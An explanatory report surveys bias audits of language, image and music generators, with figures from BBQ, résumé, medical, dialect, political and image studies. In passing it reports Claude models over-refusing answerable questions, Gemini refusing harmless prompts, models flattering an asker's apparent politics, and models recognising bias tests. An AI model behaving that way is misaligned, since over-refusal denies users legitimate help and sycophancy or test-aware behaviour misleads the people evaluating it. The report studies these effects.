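Here *r* is the share of the model's definite answers that match the stereotype. Suppose a model names someone in 10 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 8 of those answers are stereotyped. The score is 100 × 0.10 × 0.6, or 6. If only 5 were stereotyped, the score would be zero, even though the model still guessed 10 times.

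In 2021, no model got more than 67.5% of the ambiguous questions right, and up to 77% of a model's errors reinforced stereotypes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, gives these results:

| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, answerable | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 100% | 89.9% | 0.03 | −0.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 82.1% | 0.02 | −2.00 |
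| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 0.10 | −1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.6% | 72.4% | 0.55 | 1.77 |

These models rarely guess on ambiguous questions. If Anthropic uses the formula above, about 70% of Sonnet 5's few guesses matched the stereotype. The negative scores indicate a slight tendency away from stereotypes. When the text contains the answer, Mythos 5.1 is a little more likely to reply "cannot be determined" if the right answer would confirm a stereotype.

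Excessive caution is now the larger problem on BBQ. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent versions of Claude, and nearly all of Opus 4.8's errors were answers of "cannot be determined". Accuracy has recovered with Mythos 5.1, but it still gets one answerable question in ten wrong. Some of the high scores may come from familiarity with the test, which has been public since 2021.

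### One résumé, two names

A paired-prompt audit gives a model the same application under two names. Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, once each as Emily Baker and once each as Lakisha Robinson (these numbers are invented for illustration):

| | Lakisha accepted | Lakisha rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Emily accepted | 520 | 35 |
| Emily rejected | 15 | 430 |

The model accepts Emily 55.5% of the time and Lakisha 53.5%, a gap of 2 percentage points. Only the 50 résumés with different outcomes reveal anything about the effect of the name. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of split:

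(|35 − 15| − 1)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 7.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the name probably made a difference. If the splits had been 110 and 90, the gap would still have been 2 points, but the test value would have been 1.8, which chance could easily produce.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of audit on 14 models with 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The models answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the model favored applicants with White-sounding or male names.

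| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-sounding names slightly more than American employers did in an earlier field experiment, where the gap was 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White-sounding or male names, and many favored Black-sounding or female names. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black-sounding names by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.80 points. Favoring women or Black applicants is also unequal treatment, since the applications were otherwise identical.

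*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models scored applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models scored Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants, a difference too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

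This null result is stronger for hiring than for lending and triage. For hiring, extra data ruled out an average ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black applicants. For lending and triage, the study could have missed a penalty of 0.067 places, the size reported in earlier research on charitable aid. The study also turned off the models' reasoning where possible, while many systems in use leave it on.

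Companies have a legal reason to run such audits. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Medical advice and longer writing

In the largest medical audit in this area, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed the patient's social description but not the clinical facts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results from more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for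 other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

More care can harm a patient, because unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks. In their newer audit, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference in triage, but they changed only names. Names do not indicate that someone is homeless or gay, so the audit does not show that these effects have disappeared.

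Researchers can also compare longer texts. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing plans for 96 patient profiles, and researchers sorted the content into eight themes. Emotional support appeared in nearly every plan, and nurse training and event analysis appeared in 39.3%. The content varied systematically with patients' social characteristics. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, three Chinese models wrote 8,289 teaching cases, and the mix of patients did not match national statistics. This method can detect skews that a yes-or-no question would miss, but someone has to decide which differences have no medical justification.

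### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues' *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested whether language models judge writers by their dialect. The researchers gave models similar content in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writer. The models associated African American English with negative words such as "lazy". They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials.

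When the researchers asked the same models directly about African Americans, the newest ones, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave only positive words, such as "brilliant". A test that named the group would therefore have missed the prejudice in these two models.

Those models are now old, but later audits have not established whether dialect prejudice persists. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their findings on names may not apply to dialect. Low bias scores on BBQ do not settle the question either, because many of its questions mention the group explicitly.

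### Word associations

The Implicit Association Test, from psychology, measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. Someone who sorts faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" presumably associates the two. Reaction times are not useful for language models, so Bai and colleagues used a written task instead in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024).

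In one version, the model assigns a man's name, such as Ben, or a woman's, such as Julia, to each word in a list of career and family words. The score is the share of career words given to Ben, plus the share of family words given to Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets 6 of 8 career words and Julia gets 5 of 8 family words, the score is 0.75 + 0.625 − 1, or 0.375. Scores range from 0 for a balanced list to 1 for a completely stereotyped one.

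Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes on models that showed little bias when asked directly, and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the task with and without reasoning for 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. These are the average scores:

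| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the most informative because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off, whereas the OpenAI result compares two different models. Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Neutral words such as "cause", which often appears near words like "damage", kept their negative associations. The models may have learned to recognize social stereotypes and avoid them when they have room to reason.

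Associations are only indirect evidence of discrimination. The test requires the model to assign one of two names to every word, so assigning "office" to Ben does not show that the model would hire him over Julia. However, Bai and colleagues also found that models made biased choices when selecting people for social roles. Apsel and Jones compared models from 2024 and 2025, so their results do not show how the latest models perform.

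### Political slant

Political questionnaires usually place language models on the left. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that this lean changes with the topic and the wording. It also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three sets of political questions and changed only the asker's stated identity. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that the usual audits partly measure how models accommodate the apparent asker. Giving a model a single position on a left-right scale is therefore misleading.

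Models have the internal information they need for this kind of accommodation. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in one model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one random text from each party, this direction ranks the two in the correct order 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing it during generation changed the model's output, which shows that the model represents partisanship and uses it. These results don't show which party the model favors by default.

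AI companies now test longer replies as well. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing sides on 150 topics, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy. A Claude model judges whether the two replies have similar depth and quality. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 98.3% and refuses 2.1% of the prompts, compared with 94.9% and 5.1% for Mythos 5.

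These scores do not show which side received the better replies, and they depend on the judge. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 and the original judge disagreed most about Llama 4, and GPT-5 sometimes accepted neutral-sounding replies that did not do what the user had asked. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) propose a more independent standard, which compares a model's predicted votes with real parties' votes.

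OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test based on realistic conversations, starting with American English. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, and that OpenAI found political bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses. Most conversations probably have nothing to do with politics, so that percentage is a poor measure of bias in political ones. OpenAI also found that strongly worded liberal prompts made responses less objective than strongly worded conservative prompts did. This is consistent with both a left lean and accommodation to the user.

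### Gaps between languages and cultures

Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, averages 94.0% on GMMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It averages 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. Claude Sonnet 5 averages 89.0% on GMMLU and 89.3% on MILU.

An average score can hide large gaps between languages. If 36 languages scored 96% and the other six 82%, the average would still be 94.0%. Anthropic gives no scores for individual languages in its system card, although it acknowledges that output quality varies by language. Answering knowledge questions correctly also does not show that a model can write naturally in Igbo or choose suitable names and food for a story. The Arabic completions with ravioli and whiskey, mentioned earlier, were fluent but culturally wrong.

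Bias tests designed for one culture can miss stereotypes from another. BBQ was designed around American stereotypes, so a model with a perfect score might still repeat stereotypes about caste in India or regional groups in Nigeria.

### Where the skews come from

Training text contains stereotypes and represents some groups far less than others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American English made up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Filters meant to clean the data remove a disproportionate amount of this dialect.

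Post-training can add to the problem. Reward models, which learn from people's ratings, were on average 4% less accurate on texts closer to African American English and often scored the mainstream version higher. A language model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to use the dialect less. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers had trained models to avoid openly racist statements but had done nothing about covert prejudice, which would explain why the models' overt and covert prejudice differed so much.

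The reversal in hiring probably has a similar origin. Gao and colleagues think that post-training after 2023 first pushed models toward favoring minority applicants and later brought some models close to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, with gaps of +2.12 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, −0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.14 for GPT-5.4-mini. But these models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them doesn't show that post-training caused the change.

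### Remedies and side effects

The simplest remedy is to ask the model whether it could be wrong. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own answers to a word-association task when asked that question. A recruiter could ask the same question, but software that processes thousands of applications would need to ask it automatically and act on the reply. Another option is to have the model reason, which cut association scores by up to 91% in some of Apsel and Jones's tests, though they also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on more direct measures.

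Developers can change the model instead of the prompt. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) presents two methods for doing this, which reduced bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions with little loss of accuracy on the answerable ones. Measuring accuracy on answerable questions is essential because some Claude models have often declined to answer questions whose answer was in the text.

Balancing the training data would address the shortage of African American English more directly, but post-training could undo part of the improvement if the reward model still scored mainstream English higher. Preference training may also have replaced one hiring bias with its opposite and hidden dialect prejudice behind positive statements. For medical models, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* found that changes to prompts and debiasing algorithms showed promise,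 but only some of the studies it reviewed tested a remedy.

### Do benchmarks predict real decisions?

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls many common benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived situations designed to produce biased behavior. It compared them with more realistic writing tasks and found that the model rated least biased by a benchmark was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to be the least biased on those tasks.

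Simple tests still have advantages. If two prompts differ only in a name, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the name. Repeating the same test also reveals changes between versions, such as Claude's fall in accuracy on answerable questions. Realistic tests can also mislead. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions at first seemed to put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but the effect disappeared when they compared the same applications.

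Candidates also gained 0.11 places on average from being listed first. In standardized terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear.

Models may also detect that a request is a bias test. When four candidates had identical applications except for their names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This doesn't prove that the equal rankings masked a preference, because the models also ranked candidates equally when only a hobby differed. When the applications varied in quality, the models identified the request as a bias test only 2% of the time, so tests disguised this way give better evidence.

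Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several formats and planting a known bias to check that the audit can detect it. In their triage rankings, the audit measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48 but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. An employer should also test the exact format it plans to use, since a model that scores applications fairly one at a time might not rank them fairly side by side.

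## How do image generators misrepresent people and places?

A prompt for "a nurse" doesn't specify the person's sex, age or skin color, so an image generator has to fill these in. Researchers audit its defaults by running the same prompt many times.

### How an audit works

An auditor chooses a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse", generates perhaps 100 pictures, sorts the people in them by apparent sex, race or age, and compares each group's share with a baseline. Some audits are much larger. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) describes 51,300 pictures from 27 systems. The prompts combined 14 terms for race or nationality with two sexes and eight occupations, and some left out a term to show what the systems produced by default.

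Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse the bias an audit finds. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Careful audits therefore use several phrasings of a prompt.

The verdict also depends on the baseline. Suppose a generator draws 88 women in 100 pictures of nurses (all the numbers in this example are invented for illustration):

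| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Verdict on 88% |
|---|---|---|
| One country's nursing workforce | 87% | Accurate |
| Training images of nurses | 75% | Amplifies the skew by 13 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | 38 points too many women |

With 100 pictures the margin of error is about 6 points, so only the last two gaps are clearly real. The first verdict would also change in a country where 70% of nurses are women. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) uses equal shares because no single real-world distribution suits a model with users worldwide. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines world population figures with American labor statistics. Workforce figures are the natural choice for judging accuracy, and training images for finding the source of a skew. Equal shares measure variety, which a picture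 editor may want even when the profession is unbalanced.

### Classifying people by appearance

The people in generated images don't exist, so auditors can't ask them how they identify and have to judge by appearance. Most auditors use only two gender categories, which leaves out nonbinary people.

Race is harder to judge than gender. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), two people labeled 648 images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures. Their agreement on race was 0.654, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Luo and colleagues leave out the category Latino because they think it can't be recognized reliably without stereotypes.

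The software used to classify people in generated pictures also makes errors. Luo and colleagues tested CLIP, which Seshadri and colleagues used to classify gender, on 1,000 generated pictures. It matched human labels for sex 87.2% of the time, for race 71.4% and for age only 37.9%. A newer model that Luo and colleagues trained for the task reached 100%, 98.6% and 95.2%. Girrbach and colleagues found that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when little of the person was visible, so in an audit of occupations, a hard hat might determine the gender label.

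### From the first audits to Flux-1

In the first audits, in 2022 and 2023, Cho, Zala and Bansal found that image generators had learned associations with gender and skin tone from web pictures, and Naik and Nushi found skewed depictions of occupations and personality traits. Bianchi and colleagues also found that stereotypes persisted even when the prompt contradicted them.

Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, went beyond occupations to 160 topics, including emotions, family life and places. They generated over 16,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Flux-1 (2024), and collected 8,000 from Google's image search for comparison. Human annotators labeled the pictures, and the table gives percentages of the people shown in them.

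| Prompts | White, Stable Diffusion | White, Flux-1 | Women, Stable Diffusion | Women, Flux-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income roles | 70 | 96 | 5 | 2 |
| Low-income roles | 43 | 88 | 15 | 20 |
| Positive traits | 79 | 98 | 61 | 32 |
| Negative traits | 81 | 100 | 9 | 12 |
| Positive actions | 76 | 75 | 47 | 48 |
| Negative actions | 50 | 80 | 13 | 32 |

The apparent race of people in Stable Diffusion's images varied with their status. Latino people made up 3% of the doctors, chief executives and other high earners it drew, but 32% of the janitors, farmers and other low earners. Flux-1 showed a smaller contrast, mainly because almost everyone it drew was White. In Google's images, race differed much less between positive and negative prompts, although men still dominated the images of negative traits, actions and emotions.

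The large gaps are more reliable than the exact percentages, because the figures in the paper's text and tables sometimes differ. For "terrorist", the share of Middle Eastern people is above 90% for both models in the text, but 98% for Stable Diffusion and 67% for Flux-1 in the tables.

### Has gender bias fallen?

In April 2026, Luo and colleagues published BiasIG, a benchmark of 47,040 prompts about occupations, personal characteristics and relationships. They tested eight open models, none newer than 2024, and generated eight pictures per prompt. Apart from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the models were fairly balanced by sex but not by race. When asked for "an attractive person", SDXL drew women 69% of the time, White people 95% and young people 100%. PixArt-Σ drew women 83% of the time, and everyone it drew was White and young.

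The overall scores, from 82 to 89 out of 100, look better than they are. For each prompt, BiasIG compares the list of shares in the pictures with the list in the baseline:

score = 100 × (cosine similarity + 1) ÷ 2

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. If the baseline is half women and a model draws only men, the similarity is 0.71 and the score is still 85. If the model draws 25% women, the score is 95.

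This leniency may help explain why another audit's results on gender are less encouraging. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. Men made up 76.4% of the people, and 57.6% even in historically female occupations. On average, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points relative to American labor statistics. SDXL was more skewed than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. A small comparison suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was less biased on four of five occupations. Gender balance has improved in some models and on some prompts, but the evidence does not support a general decline in bias.

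Newer commercial models can show very little racial variety. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that over 96% of the people in 3,200 pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 looked White when the prompts did not specify who to show. Most were also young adults.

Luo and colleagues distinguish this uniformity from a second pattern. A model that draws White people for both "rich" and "poor" leaves out other groups, while one that draws them mainly for "rich" links race to status. All eight models leaned toward the second pattern, scoring about 63 to 66 on a scale where 50 is an even mixture of the two. More pictures of underrepresented groups might correct the first pattern, but not the second if the new pictures showed the same associations.

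Some models also fail when the prompt specifies race. They could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife, but not an East Asian husband with a White wife. Speeding up a model can also increase bias. Three faster versions of SDXL scored 86 to 88 on the BiasIG benchmark, worse than the original's 89.

### Places and countries

Porikli and Porikli found that when a prompt described a place as beautiful, rich or peaceful, 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures showed a Western setting. For places described as ugly, poor or underdeveloped, the Western share fell to 33% and the African share was 37%. Flux-1 followed a similar pattern. In Google's image search, about 62% of the places shown for the positive descriptions were Western, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern. All of Stable Diffusion's wedding pictures had a Western setting, and 83% of its pictures for prompts about religion showed Christian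 symbols.

Image generators may default to a narrower set of places than the label "Western" suggests. In Naik and Nushi's audit, prompts that named no location often produced pictures resembling the United States or Germany.

Image generators may misrepresent people and places partly because of their training data. Girrbach and colleagues found that in LAION-400M, Middle Eastern men tended to appear with weapons and the military, and Southeast Asian people with markets and food. White people tended to appear with general subjects such as health, aging and pregnancy. A model trained on such pictures has few examples of an ordinary office in Jakarta or a quiet street in Amman.

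### The same prompt in nine languages

Friedrich and colleagues built MAGBIG to test whether the language of a prompt changes who appears in the pictures. It covers 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages, and the researchers evaluated more than 1.8 million pictures from five models. For each prompt, they measured how far the share of women was from one half, then averaged the distances. A score of 0 means an even split for every prompt, and 0.5 means each prompt produced only one gender. Choosing the gender in each picture by coin flip would give a score of about 0.04 with 100 pictures per prompt.

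Every model showed strong bias in the languages it supported. The amount of bias varied between languages, but it did not follow differences in grammar. Korean and Chinese have no grammatical gender, yet prompts in both languages still produced skewed images. French and Spanish both default to masculine nouns for occupations, but one model, MultiFusion, was considerably more biased in Spanish than in French.

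The researchers then replaced job titles with neutral descriptions, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an accountant. This reduced the bias on average but left it far above what a coin flip would produce. The pictures also matched the original request less closely, and MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, up from 109. In German, the "gender star", an asterisk that joins the masculine and feminine forms of a noun, changed some pictures from men to women but rarely from women to men. The software splits such a word into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, and the ending seems to influence the picture most.

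Image generators appeared less biased when prompted in languages they had not been trained on, but only because they processed the prompts so poorly that their pictures were almost random. Auditors who don't also check whether the pictures match the prompts could wrongly conclude that such a model is fair.

### Storyboards and comics

A single portrait leaves little room for stereotypes about behavior, so Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, asked six models for photos, storyboards and four-panel comics. Their 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each describe two people without revealing which one has a certain trait or role. One prompt describes a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help with an event. The researchers judged whether each picture matched the stereotype, reversed it or left it unclear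 which person was meant.

Four commercial models produced stereotyped content in 25.9% of photos. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The table shows the changes for two of the models with English prompts, in percent.

| Model and format | Stereotyped | Reversed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, photo | 17.7 | 14.5 | 67.7 |
| GPT-Image-2, comic | 40.3 | 43.3 | 16.4 |
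| Nano Banana 2, photo | 17.4 | 10.1 | 72.5 |
| Nano Banana 2, comic | 44.9 | 36.2 | 18.8 |

Reversed stereotypes also became more common in comics, because a story has to give each character a role. Among comics that either followed or reversed the stereotype, 48% of GPT-Image-2's and 55% of Nano Banana 2's followed it, compared with 55% and 63% of such photos. The increase in English therefore occurred because fewer pictures were neutral, not because the models favored the stereotype more strongly. Among Korean comics that were not neutral, 54% to 63% followed the stereotype across the four models. Each percentage is based on at most 70 pictures, so small differences between models or languages may be due to chance.

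The comics also differed in how they explained a character's failure, which counting who gets the bad role doesn't capture. They attributed the truck driver's failure to help to confusion or incompetence, and the optometrist's to a busy schedule. Korean prompts also produced errors, including Western backgrounds, excessively traditional East Asian scenery and lettering mixed with Japanese. The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, produced neutral pictures 93.6% of the time, mostly because they followed the prompts badly.

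### Do image generators amplify the bias in their data?

Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the pictures it had learned from. They calculated

amplification = |% women in generated pictures − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so the bias was amplified by 15 percentage points. But people writing captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions included a gender word for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and only 30% of those of male mechanics. The researchers' prompts had no gender words, so a fairer comparison uses only training pictures whose captions had none either. Women made up 10% of the engineers in those pictures, the same share as in the generated ones.

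The table shows how the average amplification changed as the comparison became fairer.

| Comparison | Amplification, points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the gender. For captions that don't, it was 2.05. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch between prompts and captions, although about a third remained after the researchers matched them as closely as they could. However, they selected similar captions with a text embedding that may itself contain gender bias. The explanation makes no difference to users, who write short prompts and still get 10% women.

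Later evidence also suggests that image generators inherit bias from their training data. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often men and women appeared with more than 2,000 social categories in LAION-400M. A linear fit to these counts accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation in gender bias between categories in two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The data therefore matter a great deal, but the models may also amplify bias, because a model that exaggerated every skew by the same factor would fit a straight line equally well. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared with people who were not White.

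*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same trained model can amplify or reduce a bias depending on its settings, so a claim that a model amplifies bias is incomplete without them. Strong classifier-free guidance pushed the share of stereotyped pictures above the share in the training data, while weak guidance could bring it below. More denoising steps also led Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw more men for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", with the share ranging from 94.9% to 98.7%.

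### Prompts, fine-tuning and guidance

The cheapest remedy is to ask for diversity. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tried this on five models and five occupations, with 10 pictures for each prompt. These are some of the changes, in percent:

| Model and occupation | Women, before → after | White, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, chief executive | 70 → 100 | 10 → 40 |
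| Imagen 4, chief executive | 50 → 90 | 100 → 0 |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100 → 40 | 0 → 0 |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0 → 100 | 90 → 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 0 → 43 | 70 → 33 |

The instruction often replaced one uniform group with another. With only 10 pictures, a group that never appears could still make up to about a quarter of the generator's output, but the largest changes are too big to be chance.

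Luo and colleagues tested three more elaborate methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 86.6 without them. PreciseDebias, which has a language model rewrite the prompt, raised the score to 93.4. Fine-tuning the image generator raised it to 92.3. FairDiffusion, which steers the picture toward a chosen group during denoising, raised it to 89.2. If bias is measured as the gap between the score and 100, these methods removed about 51%, 42% and 19% of it. Friedrich and colleagues found FairDiffusion much more effective than neutral wording, but Friedrich also led its development.

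Adding racial terms to prompts to make pictures more racially varied could also make them less varied by gender. When the prompt was "tennis player", 51% of the people SDXL Turbo drew were women. Adding "Black" reduced this to 40%, and adding "South Asian" reduced it to 22%.

A developer could reduce bias without further training by using fewer generation steps. Roos and colleagues found that picture quality leveled off while the bias was still rising, so this change would sacrifice little quality. The benefit is small, however, since at least 94.9% of the lawyers pictured were still men.

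### Gemini's historical pictures

The best-known case of overcorrection occurred in February 2024, three weeks after Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on February 22 that Google had paused the feature.

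The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail.

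The first fault shows why no fixed baseline works for every prompt. Varied faces suit a prompt for "football players", but a prompt for German soldiers in 1943 already limits who should appear. Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024, starting with paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* attributes the return to technical improvements and more testing. The nearly all-White pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image show that a later Google model could have the opposite fault, but we can't tell from them whether Google had weakened its earlier correction.

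## Whose music do music generators leave out or distort?

Music generators imitate some traditions much better than others, and the ones they imitate badly are scarce in the datasets researchers use. *Music for All* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found that non-Western genres make up only 5.7% of the hours in existing music datasets. Another survey by members of the same team, covering more than a million hours, put the share of music from the Global South at 14.6%.

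The 14.6% seems to describe a much smaller set of recordings than the million hours suggest. The survey sorted about 1.1 million hours by genre, but its figures for regions add up to only about 11,500 hours:

| Region | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6,128 | 53.4% |
| East Asia | 2,818 | 24.5% |
| America, without Latin America | 922 | 8.0% |
| South Asia | 589 | 5.1% |
| Middle East | 570 | 5.0% |
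| Latin America | 333 | 2.9% |
| Central Asia | 57 | 0.5% |
| Oceania | 42 | 0.4% |
| Africa | 28 | 0.2% |

The survey assigns the first three regions to the Global North, and they have 85.9% of these hours. The remaining 14.1% is close to the published figure. If most of the other million hours are Western pop and rock, the share of non-Western music in the whole collection is much lower, as in *Music for All*. The two surveys also count different things. A Brazilian rock song comes from the Global South, but its genre is Western.

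Either way, some traditions are almost absent. The African recordings would take little more than a day to play. Neither survey covers the training data of commercial services such as Suno and Udio. The companies do not disclose it, so researchers can only study what those services produce.

### Songs for artists from 79 countries

In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2025), Solak, Grötschla and colleagues tested Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion with prompts based on real artists. They collected artists' profiles from Wikipedia and the music database MusicBrainz, taking at most 374 artists per country so that a few countries would not dominate. Google's Gemini turned each profile into a short description of the artist's style and wrote new lyrics. The description for one Turkish band included Turkish folk, Sufi music, Anatolian rock, male vocals and satirical lyrics.

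The four services turned these prompts into 73,792 songs, with lyrics in 147 languages. The resulting dataset, GlobalDISCO, pairs them with 92,859 real tracks, up to ten of the most viewed for each artist. The researchers converted all the music into embeddings with three different networks and measured how far the generated songs were from the real ones. They used the Fréchet audio distance and a newer measure, the kernel audio distance, which is based on this quantity:

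average similarity among generated songs + average similarity among real songs − 2 × average similarity between generated and real songs

Suppose the average similarity is 0.5 within each set and 0.3 between them. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.3), or 0.4. If songs were as similar across the sets as within them, the result would be zero. The table gives some of the published scores for the embedding network MuQ-MuLan. These scores are on a larger scale.

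| Artists' region | Suno | Udio | Mureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 10.2 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Western Europe | 10.3 | 4.5 | 15.4 |
| Latin America | 13.5 | 5.3 | 19.8 |
| Eastern Asia | 16.0 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| Southern Asia | 21.7 | 6.9 | 23.5 |
| Northern Africa | 21.8 | 10.8 | 23.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 19.7 | 8.8 | 22.4 |

All three services did worse for Africa and Southern Asia than for Northern America. The services also differed so much that Udio's songs for North African artists were about as close to the real music as Suno's songs for North American artists.

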